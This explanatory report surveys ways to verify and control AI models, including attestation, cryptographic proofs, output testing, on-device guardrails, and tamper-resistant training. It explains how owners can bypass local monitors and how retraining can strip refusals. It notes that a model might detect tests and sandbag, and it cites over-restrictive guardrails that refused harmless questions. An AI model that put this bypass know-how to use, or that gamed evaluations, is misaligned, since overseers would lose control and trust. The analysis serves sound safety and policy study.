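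The result would still depend on how well the test matched real use. If a monitor caught all 500 harmful prompts in a test, this would rule out miss rates above about 0.6% at 95% confidence, but only for similar prompts, and an attacker would look for other kinds. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better, or deliberately do worse, than it does with users.

The design also lets a developer have a compressed version of a model tested and then serve the full one, with proof that the compressed version came from the full one. But the two can behave differently, so a score for the compressed version is indirect evidence about the full one. The prototype's knowledge scores suggest such a difference, although that comparison also involved different settings.

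The method also depends on the same hardware as any other attestation. Schnabl and colleagues assumed that memory encryption would keep out physical attackers, but later attacks on Intel and AMD chips have undermined that assumption. The researchers suggest running the test on several vendors' TEEs so that users can choose which result to trust, but a flaw in any one of those TEEs could leak the model or the questions.

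### Proving an answer with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without relying on special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Like a hash, it fixes them without revealing them. After each answer, the provider computes a proof of this statement, where *c* is the commitment, *x* the prompt, *y* the answer, *M* the model's calculation and θ the secret weights:

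there is some θ such that Commit(θ) = c and M(θ, x) = y

The user's device can check the proof far faster than it could run the model. If the cryptography is sound, the provider can't prove a false statement, even if it breaks open every server it owns.

Producing the proof is slow because the prover has to turn billions of calculations into a form the cryptography can handle. An online survey by dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, collects published figures from several research teams.

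| System | What it proved | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | An answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes to produce a proof; proof under 200 kilobytes |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Output from Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters | About 150 seconds per token on one processor core |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | One result from an image-recognition model with 15 million parameters | About 2.2 seconds |
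| NANOZK (2026) | A language model's work, one layer at a time | 5.5-kilobyte proof per layer; 24 milliseconds to check |

At 150 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours to prove. More processor cores would shorten this, but every language-model time in the survey is too slow for a chat app. The times also can't be used to rank the systems, because they come from different machines and measure different things.

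The proof doesn't hide the prompt from the provider, who needs it to run the model and could store a copy. Many systems also replace some of the model's calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, so the proven model may differ slightly from the original. Like a hash, the commitment doesn't show that the weights are safe.

Proving only the monitor's verdict might be more practical. A small text classifier needs far fewer calculations than the main model, and the image-recognition result suggests a proof might take seconds. The user's device could then refuse to display any answer without proof that the committed monitor had approved it. This would protect users from a provider who secretly turned the monitor off, but it wouldn't protect them if the monitor itself was bad.

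Other schemes save time by checking only part of the work. In one scheme from the company Ritual, described by dcolley, the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals a few randomly chosen pieces. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but each check may miss fraud. If each check had a 1% chance of exposing a provider who always cheats, and the checks were independent, 300 of them would expose the provider about 95% of the time.

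"Optimistic" schemes accept an answer unless someone reruns the calculation and objects. They add little computation, but the period for objections can last about seven days, and at least one honest person has to be checking the answers. Challengers also need the model's weights, which rules out most closed models.

### Testing a service from outside

A provider can save money by answering with a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one it advertises. It can also weaken the model for selected requests, as Anthropic's original hidden safeguard in Fable 5 did. Statistical tests check the service's outputs for such changes.

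One method, SVIP, requires the provider's help. With each answer, the provider returns a compressed summary of the numbers the model computed internally. The user has a secret that determines what a summary from the right model should look like, and checks the returned summary against that. According to dcolley, the check takes less than a hundredth of a second and the error rate in published tests is under 5%. A trusted party has to train the checking software on the model beforehand, so SVIP is awkward for a company that updates its models often.

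An error rate of 5% is too high to accuse a provider based on one answer, but it matters much less over many answers. If the errors were independent, an honest provider would fail about one check in 20, and a provider running the wrong model would fail about 19 in 20.

A tester can check the service without the provider's help by comparing it with a trusted copy of the model. The tester asks both the same questions many times and checks whether the answers occur with the same frequency. Suppose the advertised model answers "yes" to an ambiguous question 60% of the time, and a substitute does so 40% of the time. About 65 answers are enough to catch the substitute 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider. If the substitute says "yes" 58% of the time, the tester needs about 6,500 answers. A cheap substitute is therefore fairly easy to catch. Light compression is hard to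 detect from a single question, but asking many different questions helps because small differences add up.

Some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. These contain much more information than the words themselves, so a tester needs fewer requests, but many providers restrict or disable the feature.

Outside tests work poorly for closed models because nobody outside the provider has a trusted copy to compare against. Testers can save old answers and look for changes, but a harmless update, a new standing instruction or a new filter can also change the answers. A provider that recognises a tester can also serve that account the genuine model and everyone else a cheaper one.

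Rare changes are even harder to find. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect about one request in 3,300. A tester who asked ordinary questions would almost never have triggered it, and one who asked about AI development would have needed an unweakened Fable 5 for comparison.

| Method | What it can show | Whom or what the user must trust | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Which software a machine loaded | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, and the people who read the code | Little, according to dcolley |
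| Attested audit | How an identified model scored on an identified test | The same parties, and the auditor's choice of test | 2.2 times an ordinary processor and about 48 times a GPU in the prototype of Schnabl and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That committed weights produced an answer | The cryptography, and the source of the commitment | Minutes to hours for a language model |
| Sampled proof | That cheating is unlikely to go unnoticed for long | The cryptography, and enough repeated checks | Milliseconds per answer |
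| Optimistic scheme | That nobody has successfully challenged the answer | At least one honest challenger | Up to about seven days |
| SVIP | That a provider's internal numbers fit the expected model | The party that trained the checking software | Under a hundredth of a second; up to 5% errors |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | That a service's answers resemble those of the advertised model | The copy, and equal treatment of testers and users | Dozens to thousands of requests |

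Attestation is the only method here that consumer services already use at scale, and it is fast enough to use in every conversation. Comparing answers gives weaker evidence, but it is a good second check because a forged hardware report doesn't help a provider pass it. If a server attests to one open-weight model but its answers match a different one, outsiders have good reason to investigate, even if they cannot tell from the answers whether the chip, the software or their own copy of the model is at fault.

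## Can these controls work on a machine the user owns?

A user can try to trick a monitor on a provider's server but cannot edit it. On the user's own laptop, the monitor is a file the user can edit. The user can also bypass it. Suppose a program runs a small model and sends every answer through a classifier before displaying it. However good the classifier is, whoever controls the machine can run the same model with a different program that never calls the classifier. The monitor then fails Anderson's requirement that the system invoke it every time, even though nobody has altered the monitor.

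Shutdown is just as difficult. A downloaded model doesn't need an account the provider could suspend or a server the provider could turn off. A program could require a lease before it runs the model, but the owner could run the model with another program that doesn't require one.

Owning a machine doesn't always mean controlling it. Most phone owners cannot replace the operating system, because secure boot rejects software the manufacturer has not signed. How well a control resists tampering therefore depends on whether the model is part of a locked operating system, sealed inside the device's hardware, or stored as an ordinary file.

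### Models that come with the operating system

Apple and Google both let other companies' apps use a language model that comes with the phone. Apple's has about 3 billion parameters, and apps reach it through a set of tools called the Foundation Models framework. According to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), the framework includes guardrails, which are runtime monitors that Apple trained to block harmful content. They check all of the model's input, including the app's own instructions, and all of its output. When they block something, the app receives an error and decides what to tell the user.

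Early versions blocked a lot of harmless text. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer reported that a test version refused to name the capital of France but answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next test version fixed this. Another developer, building an assistant for campers, found that the guardrails blocked more than half of the prompts, including some about purifying water.

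A reply in the thread, evidently from Apple's team, apologised and pointed to a permissive setting that turns the guardrails off for tasks such as summarising a news article. This makes sense for text the user already has, since a summary of a murder report adds little danger beyond the report itself. But the model can still refuse because of its training. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, the developer who started the thread considered these refusals worse in one way than a veto. A veto produces an error that the app can recognise, while a refusal looks like any other answer, so the app has to check the text to detect the failure.

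The permissive setting also covers only plain text. The default guardrails stay on for structured output, such as a name and a date of birth in separate fields, which apps often need. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes a test of a snooker app on the iOS 27 beta. The guardrails blocked questions about Judd Trump, a professional player, apparently because of his surname. With the permissive setting, the app could get a paragraph about him but not the structured data it needed to display a player card.

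Google's equivalent is Gemini Nano, which Android apps access through a system service called AICore. Google's *Gemini Nano* says AICore has built-in safety filters. Under Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), developers may not try to bypass those filters, try to extract the model's weights, or use the service in apps that people under 18 are likely to use. Developers can write their own prompts for Gemini Nano, but Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes them solely responsible for the safety of the resulting app.

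| Control | What the app's developer can do |
|---|---|
| Apple's guardrails on plain text | Turn them off for tasks that transform existing text |
| Apple's guardrails on structured output | Nothing; the default stays on |
| Refusals that Apple trained into the model | Reduce them with better instructions, though not reliably |
| Google's safety filters | Nothing that the terms allow |
| The app's own instructions and filters | Change or remove them, within the terms |

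Some of these limits are only contractual. Apple lets developers train its model further by adding a small set of weights called an adapter. This training could in principle weaken the model's refusals. Apple (2025) defines an adapter in its licence as something that serves a purpose its acceptable-use rules permit. A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* also requires developers to maintain "reasonable guardrails" of their own and keep adapters compatible with the current model, so an adapter may stop working when Apple updates the system.

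The guardrails protect access to only one model on the phone. Apple's *Foundation Models* explains how an app can use the same framework with an open-source model that runs on the device. One developer in the forum thread was considering a downloaded model as a fallback for text that Apple's guardrails rejected. An app can therefore avoid Apple's filter without tampering with it, and the user may never know which model wrote the answer.

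The arrangement is fairly strong against an ordinary user, who cannot edit the guardrails without defeating the operating system's protections. The manufacturer can also repair a flaw in the next update. Apple and Google, which write the guardrails, can weaken them most easily, followed by developers who use the permissive setting. An attacker who takes over the operating system may be able to bypass the guardrails entirely, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the device is meant to resist such an attacker.

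### Sealing a model inside a phone

Many phones already have a TEE built on TrustZone, a feature of processors designed by Arm. TrustZone divides the machine into a "normal world", which runs the operating system and apps, and a "secure world", whose memory the normal world cannot read. Manufacturers have mostly used the secure world for small jobs such as storing keys, but a language model needs much more memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 take up 7.5 GB, nearly half the memory of a 16 GB phone.

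TrustZone makes this harder because it can protect only a few regions of memory, each of which must be one unbroken block. On a phone that has been in use for a while, the free memory is scattered, so the operating system has to move other apps' data to make room. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that setting aside 8 GB this way took 6.44 seconds on a development board, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory.

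The secure world also can't normally use the NPU, the part of the chip that speeds up AI calculations. Without it, the model took 30 seconds instead of 2 to process a 128-token prompt before it could begin answering.

Two recent prototypes remove most of these delays. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep a company's model secret from the phone's user. The weights stay encrypted in storage. A language model always uses its weights in the same order, so the system can start calculating with the early layers while it loads and decrypts the later ones. The system also splits the NPU driver. About 1,000 lines of code in the secure world start the protected jobs, while the original driver, estimated at over 60,000 lines, stays outside and handles scheduling and power.

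FlexServe separates permission to manage memory from permission to read it. A small program called a monitor (not the kind that vetoes an AI's answers) controls a table of the memory pages the operating system can reach. When the model needs a page, the monitor removes it from the table. The operating system can still request the page back when other apps run short of memory, but it cannot read what the model has stored there. Because the pages can be anywhere in memory, the system no longer needs an unbroken block, and allocating 8 GB takes 0.57 seconds.

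| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first word | 5.2% to 28.3% longer than for an unprotected model loaded from storage | On average about a tenth of the wait with a simple TrustZone design |
| Speed after the first word | 1.3% to 4.9% slower than without protection | 0.57% to 6.29% slower than without protection |
| Effect on other apps | Up to 6.7% slower while the model reads the prompt | 97.2% of normal performance |
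| Attacks outside its scope | Physical, side-channel and denial-of-service | Physical, side-channel and denial-of-service |

How much TZ-LLM slows a model down depends on the comparison. Its wait for the first word was up to 8.5 times as long as that of an unprotected model that stays in memory all day. But keeping a model loaded can slow other programs. Wu and colleagues found that permanently reserving 8 GB of secure memory cut a database program's throughput by 43%. Both teams used development boards with 16 GB of memory, so a commercial phone with a faster chip could give different figures.

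Neither prototype was built to enforce a runtime monitor, but either could. A company could encrypt the weights so that only the secure world could decrypt them, and put the monitor and its gate there too. A user who had taken over the operating system could then still ask the model questions, but would get only the answers the gate released. The code would also be small enough to examine closely. FlexServe's memory monitor has about 4,500 lines and its model-running software about 8,300, compared with 40 million for Linux. But a neural classifier added to that code would still be impossible to test completely.

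The protection would cover only what happens inside the secure world. In FlexServe, a compromised operating system can change a question before an ordinary app sends it, and the answer before the user reads it. FlexServe signs a record of each request and response so that others can detect such changes, but the compromised system can also alter the app so that it skips the check. This weakness matters more when the user is the victim of an attack than when the user is the one the control must resist, because in the second case the control only has to withhold the dangerous answer.

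Physical access is a more serious weakness. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, and Wang and colleagues leave defence against physical attacks to future hardware that does. A phone's owner can work on the device at home, undisturbed, for years. Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees that would use a tamper-responding enclosure against such an owner, but their design is for data-centre chips.

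Every phone would also hold the same weights, so the company would have to stop every owner from extracting them. If a million people had the model and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of extracting the weights, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%. Once one person published the weights, anyone with a suitable computer could run the model without the monitor.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

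A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it has released the weights, because anyone can download them as an ordinary file, copy them and pass them on. The developer can delete the original download page, publish a safer version or change the licence, but the copies already on people's computers will keep working as before.

Shutdown methods that work elsewhere all require some control over the machine. A counter that blocks old versions works only if the owner cannot replace the software that reads it. Destroying an encryption key has no effect on a file that was never encrypted. Remote attestation could let a website refuse to serve a computer that runs an unapproved model, but it would not stop the model from running.

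Most proposals to verify how people use AI hardware deliberately exclude home computers. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly so that verification doesn't intrude on smaller-scale activity. This is a sensible limit on surveillance, but it means such systems would not detect someone running a modified model on a laptop.

A developer can still supply a monitor with an open-weight model, and many users will keep it. A company that builds a children's app, for example, has good reason to want one. The monitor protects owners who keep it from the model's mistakes and from malicious text. But any owner can remove it, so researchers have looked for safeguards built into the weights themselves.

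### Training a model to resist further training

Developers usually train a model on a huge collection of text first, then train it further to refuse dangerous requests. This second step changes the model's answers more than the information stored in its weights. Someone who has the weights can train the model again, which often removes the refusals long before it damages the model's other abilities.

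Tamirisa and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced a method called TAR. They simulated attacks during training. At each step, the software makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy as an attacker might, and measures how much of the safeguard is left. It then adjusts the original so that the safeguard would survive better. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise:

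λ₁ × average over attacks A of L_safe(A(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_safe is large when the attack has undone the safeguard, and L_retain is large when the model has lost its ordinary abilities. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms. Without the second term, training could minimize the first by producing a model that is useless for everything.

The team tested TAR on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using 28 attacks of up to 5,000 training steps. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. After most of the attacks, the model still did little better than guessing. Earlier safeguards had generally failed much sooner. TAR also removed some of the model's general knowledge.

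Later tests were much less favourable. Qi and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), found that small changes to the test conditions made TAR's protection collapse. They warned that such evaluations can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. Che and colleagues, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), found that leading methods for removing knowledge from a model could be undone within 16 steps of further training.

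Part of the reason is that the formula averages over the attacks the designers simulate, while a real attacker can choose a different one. Jailbreak testing has the same weakness, but a provider that discovers a new jailbreak can retrain its server's monitor that week. The developer of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope people switch to it. TAR is now best read as an early demonstration that simulating attacks can improve resistance, rather than as a safeguard to rely on.

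### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed text about biological threats from the data before training, so that the model would never learn it. A lightweight check searched every document for suspicious terms, and a classifier examined the documents it flagged. Anthropic uses the same kind of cascade to monitor conversations. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

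O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The researchers report that this was more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards that developers add after the main training.

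The result is plausible because the attacker has to teach the model something new, rather than just bring back knowledge it already has. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the roughly 550 billion that the team used to train each model, and a well-funded attacker could use more or better text. The experiment therefore gives a lower limit on how much text one kind of attack needs, but doesn't show that the knowledge can never be put back.

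Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous facts that appeared in the prompt, as they would if a search tool had found them. An assistant connected to the web would therefore need other safeguards. Filtering is much less of an obstacle to someone who has the right documents and wants them explained than to someone without access to the facts.

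Filtering training data also would not suit every danger. A developer can leave out the specialised facts needed to grow a pathogen with little effect on other users, but writing a fraudulent email takes the same skill as writing any convincing email. A developer also has to choose the filter before paying for training, and cannot apply it to models already released.

A perfect filter would limit what every copy of the model can do, even without the owner's cooperation. But nobody could use it to monitor a copy or to shut down one that turned out to be dangerous in some other way.

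### The graphics card that slowed itself down

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what people do with hardware they own. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not find them. In February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, without slowing games. Nvidia said that a secure exchange between the card's chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that operates the card) would keep owners from removing the limit.

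The limiter first failed within three weeks, when Nvidia published a test driver containing internal development code that turned the limiter off on some machines. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. In May Nvidia began selling more models with a revised limiter.

By August 2021, makers of mining software had recovered about 70% of the normal mining speed of the graphics cards Nvidia had limited. In February 2022, a group that had stolen internal data from Nvidia demanded that the company remove the limiter. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the limiter's first release, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Four months later, Ethereum stopped using mining, which removed the main reason for the limiter.

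The limiter was still of some use, because Nvidia only needed to make its cards less attractive to miners during a shortage, and owners earned less from a card that mined at half or 70% speed. Slowing an AI model down would do little to control dangerous answers, because a dangerous answer that takes twice as long to arrive is just as dangerous.

Detecting misuse of AI would also be much harder than detecting Ethereum mining, which was one fixed calculation with a recognisable pattern. A language model performs the same kinds of calculation whether it is writing a recipe or helping someone make a weapon, so a detector in the chip could perhaps detect that a model was running but not what it was being used for. To classify the content, it would need access to the text, and it would then have the same problems as any other classifier.

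The incentives also differ, so the comparison may be too pessimistic. Miners earned more every day from each card they unlocked, so many skilled people worked on defeating the limiter. Most phone assistant users would gain little from removing the monitor. A lock on a consumer product might therefore last longer than Nvidia's did, as long as the model behind it was not valuable enough to attract the same effort. But once someone found a way past the lock, others could use the result without the same skill, as the miners did.

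### Who is held, and for how long

The next table gives a judgement for each arrangement. The time periods in it are rough because no company has published a long record of attacks on any of these controls when they are used for AI.

| Arrangement | Whom it can resist | Who can get past it | How long it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails in a locked operating system | Ordinary users, and app developers where no permissive setting applies | The system's maker; an app that brings its own model; anyone who takes over the system | Until someone finds a flaw, and again after each repair |
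| Model and monitor inside the phone's TEE | Users and malicious software, even with control of the operating system | Someone with enough skill and physical access | Unknown, since only prototypes exist; permanently lost once the weights leak |
| Separate monitor for an open-weight model | Malicious text, and mistakes by a willing owner | The owner | No time at all against an owner who objects |
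| Refusals trained into open weights | Users who do not modify the model | Anyone able to train it further | A short time after release |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of open weights | Users without the missing facts, including some who train the model further | Someone with enough of the right text | Longest of the open-weight safeguards, but tested only up to a fixed amount of training |

A developer can combine these arrangements by keeping the most dangerous abilities on servers it controls. A phone might run a small model with filtered training data and send harder requests to a server that has a monitor and a working off switch. Someone who removed the monitor from the phone's model would have an unrestricted copy of only the weaker model. This depends on the small model staying relatively harmless, so the developer would have to test it without its monitor before every release.

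## What do locked controls cost users and the public?

A lock that keeps an owner from removing a monitor can also keep them from repairing the machine, running other software on it, or using it after its maker goes out of business. People have argued about these drawbacks since the early 2000s, when Microsoft, Intel and other companies planned to build remote attestation into personal computers under the name "trusted computing".

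### Whose orders should a computer follow?

Under the trusted computing plan, a chip in the PC would record a hash of the software that started up and release decryption keys only if the machine was in an approved state. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Ross Anderson (2003) traced part of the idea to the reference monitor in James Anderson's 1972 study, and argued that the plan would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. A film company could refuse to send a film to any player it had not approved, and a word processor could encrypt documents so that no rival program could read them.

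Owners could turn the chip off, but it would then withhold the keys to their files. Ross Anderson gave the example of a law firm that has received protected documents from a thousand clients and wants to change word processors. The firm would need every client's permission to move its files. He cited economists who value a software company at roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor, which gives the company a strong reason to raise that cost.

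Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argues in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that a computer should obey its owner. He contrasts trusted computing with GPG, a free encryption program that lets someone who decrypts a document copy or forward it. A trusted-computing program could display the document but prevent the reader from copying or forwarding it. With such a program, an employee whose manager emailed an illegal order could not pass it to a reporter.

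Ross Anderson wrongly predicted that the cost of turning the chip off would be "simply intolerable" by 2008. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman said that the chips had failed as a way to enforce copy protection and were not dangerous. In a second postscript in 2022, he said that a newer version could enforce it and that Android phones already used remote attestation against their owners.

The argument about switching costs applies well to AI assistants, which may hold years of a user's notes and conversations. If only the company's own app can decrypt them, a user who leaves for a rival loses them. Stallman's principle is harder to apply because what an owner does with a model can harm someone else. Ross Anderson mentions an example from Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe: a car's odometer should be tamper-resistant because its owner may want to alter it before selling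 the car. A monitor that withholds instructions for a nerve agent has a similar justification, but one that stops an adult from summarising a crime report does not. The odometer lock also affects only the odometer, whereas a locked operating system restricts everything the owner might install.

### An attestation that the owner can change

In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003), who worked for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), tried to keep the security benefits without the loss of control. He supported the parts of the plan that kept programs out of each other's memory, protected the keyboard and screen from spying, and tied stored data to the program that created it. His main objection was to remote attestation.

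At the time, some banks said their websites required Microsoft's browser. Customers got around this by setting another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would have ended this workaround, because the customer could not change the report identifying the real browser. Schoen also worried about programs such as Samba, free software that can replace a Windows file server. If Microsoft's software required an attestation before connecting, it could shut Samba out permanently.

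He proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner who was physically at the computer and entered the right credentials make it report that it was running any software they chose. Malware could not do this, so a report would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. An employer that owned its workers' laptops would hold the credentials and could still enforce its rules. CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post on a Princeton University blog, agreed that the change would largely remove the loss of control while preserving most of the security benefits.

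Schoen acknowledged that the override would prevent some uses of attestation. With the override, attestation could no longer stop cheating in online games or let a research project trust calculations done on strangers' computers. The override would also make it hard to enforce "paternalist" policies that protect users from their own mistakes.

An unsigned blog post, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), replied that the override would make attestation useless and that it would be simpler to remove attestation altogether. It compared the override to fixing the limits of digital certificates by letting anyone forge them. It also argued that attestation takes nothing away from users, because some services would not exist without it and anyone who dislikes a service's terms can decline to use it.

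The reply is right about relying parties that want to protect their customers from thieves. Suppose malware has altered 5 phones in 1,000 and owners have deliberately altered another 15. If all 15 owners use the override, a bank that checks attestations can detect the 5 infected phones but not the other 15. The check doesn't help a bank that suspects its own customers, because the phones they altered send the same report as unaltered ones.

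For AI, the effect of an override depends on who owns the machine that attests:

| Machine that attests | Who checks the report | Effect of an owner override |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's server | The user's phone | The provider could hide software that reads users' messages |
| An employee's laptop | The employer's AI service | Little, since the employer is the owner |
| A user's phone | An AI app or a website | The user could run a different operating system without losing access, but the service could not detect an owner who commits fraud |
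| A user's laptop | A key server that requires a monitor | The user could get the model's weights without the monitor |

Schoen was writing about home computers. His argument is strongest for a phone that has to pass a check by an app or website, and weakest for a provider's server, where attestation protects users from the provider. On a user's laptop, losing the monitor matters if the model is dangerous, but a developer has good reason to keep such a model on a server and leave the owner in control of the laptop.

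### A web that checks the browser

Google tried to bring remote attestation to the web in 2023. Wiser (2023) announced the Web Environment Integrity proposal in *Intent to Prototype*. It would let websites request a signed report on a visitor's device and software. According to 9to5Google, its intended uses included detecting fake engagement on social media, automated traffic, phishing and attempts to take over accounts.

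Critics thought websites would use the reports to reject software they disliked. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* made this case. The EFF argues that a site could turn people away until they disabled their ad blockers. The same checks could affect people with photosensitive epilepsy or poor contrast vision who use add-ons to make pages safe or legible.

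On 2 November 2023, Google announced that its Chrome team had dropped the proposal after the feedback (Google, 2023). It planned to test a narrower version for video and audio that Android apps embed from other companies. Google said the reports would contain no user or device identifiers and that it had no plans to extend the system.

Apple had already released a similar system, Private Access Tokens. The journalist Thomas Claburn, quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), considered it less worrying because far fewer people use Apple's browser than Chrome. A site that accepted only Apple devices would lose most of its visitors, but if 95% of visitors could pass a check, a site might accept losing the other 5%.

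A new version of reCAPTCHA, the Google service that many websites use to tell people from bots, has reopened the dispute. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* explains that when the new version flags a visitor as a possible bot, it prompts them to scan a QR code with a phone. Android phones without a recent version of Google Play Services, Google's background software, fail this check. The forum thread *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops* points out that people on Windows and other computers would also need an iPhone or a Google-certified Android phone.

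Doctorow (2026), writing for the EFF in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, argued that the new system is as bad as the one Google withdrew. It is narrower in one respect, since only visitors flagged as suspicious must scan a code with a phone. But people who block trackers or use unusual software may be flagged more often. The check could also stop an AI agent sent to book a table, so the user would have to scan the code themselves.

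### Locked out of the bank app

Android apps already use attestation widely. Through Google's Play Integrity service, an app can check whether it is running unaltered on a device that Google recognises. Many banking and government apps do not work if the check fails. Google presents the service as a privacy-preserving defence against fraud and abuse. In October 2025, it added prompts that an app can show after a failed check to guide the user back to a state that Google recognises (Google, 2025).

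A user whose phone fails an integrity check because of malware may welcome that help, but it is no use to someone who deliberately installed GrapheneOS, a version of Android with stronger security and privacy protections. Stallman notes that some bank apps will not run on it. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) reported the GrapheneOS project's complaint that Google and Apple use such checks to tie people to their own hardware and software. As of May 2026, neither company had responded.

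The dispute also affects public services. The technical documents for the European Union's age-verification app listed checks based on Google's Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent. In a GitHub discussion, *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a participant urged the developers to abandon the plan. If they kept it, Europeans would need a phone approved by one of these two American companies to prove their age through the app.

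Some smaller companies want to replace Google's check, Play Integrity, with their own. Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?* describes UnifiedAttestation, an open-source system from the phone maker Volla and partners including Murena, which sells phones without Google's software. The companies would review and certify each other's systems. GrapheneOS opposes this too, because phone makers would still decide which operating systems people could use with their apps. It wants regulators to abolish Play Integrity. According to Hardwareluxx's *Android ohne Google*, GrapheneOS proposes that banks and governments publish their security requirements and let independent bodies certify any device that meets them.

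By November 2026 the dispute had spread to phone makers. GrapheneOS is now available on a Motorola phone as well as Google's Pixels. TechSpot's *GrapheneOS accuses Google of pressuring phone makers to stay away* (2026) reported the project's claim that Google had been asking manufacturers whether they worked with it, citing the terms of their licenses for Google's apps. GrapheneOS had not named the manufacturers, so outsiders could not check the claim. GrapheneOS also credited Google's engineers with adding support for its browser to Google's software. Rudra's *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (2026) reported the project's prediction that Google will start locking Pixels against other operating systems.

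These cases weaken the argument that people can simply decline to attest, because refusing is much harder when a bank or a government demands it than when a game does. Banks still have a legitimate reason to check phones, and an owner override would let owners hide deliberate changes from them. Independent certification seems better, because the reports would stay accurate but no phone maker could use them to exclude a rival. GrapheneOS already favours Android's hardware attestation, which lets an app accept any operating system whose keys it recognises. An AI company that wants to check its users' phones could use the same method.

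### When the servers go dark

Many AI devices stop working when their maker turns off its servers. Humane's AI Pin, a $699 wearable assistant that needed a monthly subscription, reached its first customers in April 2024. On 18 February 2025, Humane announced that it was selling most of its assets to HP for $116 million and that the pins would lose their connection on 28 February. After that date, the pins could not make calls, send messages or answer questions, though offline features such as checking the battery level still worked.

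Humane offered refunds only for pins still within its 90-day return period, which meant those shipped on or after 15 November 2024. Hobbyists have since written replacement software for the pin, including PenumbraOS, but installing it takes technical skill.

Owners of Moxie, a $799 robot companion for children, fared somewhat better. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after a funding round fell through. The robot needed Embodied's servers to hold a conversation, and the company said it could not afford refunds. But it released OpenMoxie, server software that owners can run on a home computer, and an update that lets the robot connect to it. Owners had to install the update while Embodied's servers were still running. OpenMoxie uses OpenAI's models, so the robot still depends on a company's servers, but its owner can now change the software that connects to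 them.

Legislators could require companies to warn customers, give refunds or release code. A longer warning than Humane's ten days would give people more time to save their data, but it would not keep the device working. A refund could depend on how long the buyer had used the product. If the law spread the price over five years, someone who had used a $699 pin for ten months would get back about $580. Refunds work only if the company has money. A company like Embodied would need insurance or a fund set aside from each sale, which would raise the price.

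Releasing code costs a failing company much less, and it can save a product, as it did with Moxie. If the device accepts only the old server, the duty would also have to include an update that lets owners choose another. The duty should not require the company to publish its signing key, because anyone could then sign malicious software for a robot that has a camera and microphone in a child's bedroom.

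These duties would need an exception for safety shutdowns, because a company that turned off a dangerous model should not have to publish it. A broad exception would be easy to abuse, since a company could call any unprofitable product unsafe. A better exception would cover only the dangerous part of a product and require an outside body to confirm the danger. A robot whose language model gives harmful advice could then keep working with a different model.

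### The control as a target

Whoever takes over a shutdown mechanism can deny the product to everyone who uses it. Ross Anderson imagined a US president with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off all the PCs there, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. He admitted he was exaggerating slightly. For consumer AI, the immediate danger is smaller, but it grows as people rely more on an assistant for medical reminders or running a business.

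An attacker may also be able to deny service without touching the switch. Because Fable 5's classifiers also check files, a document containing text that looks dangerous could interrupt the work of an innocent user who opens it. A more sensitive monitor stops more attacks on the model but makes this sabotage easier.

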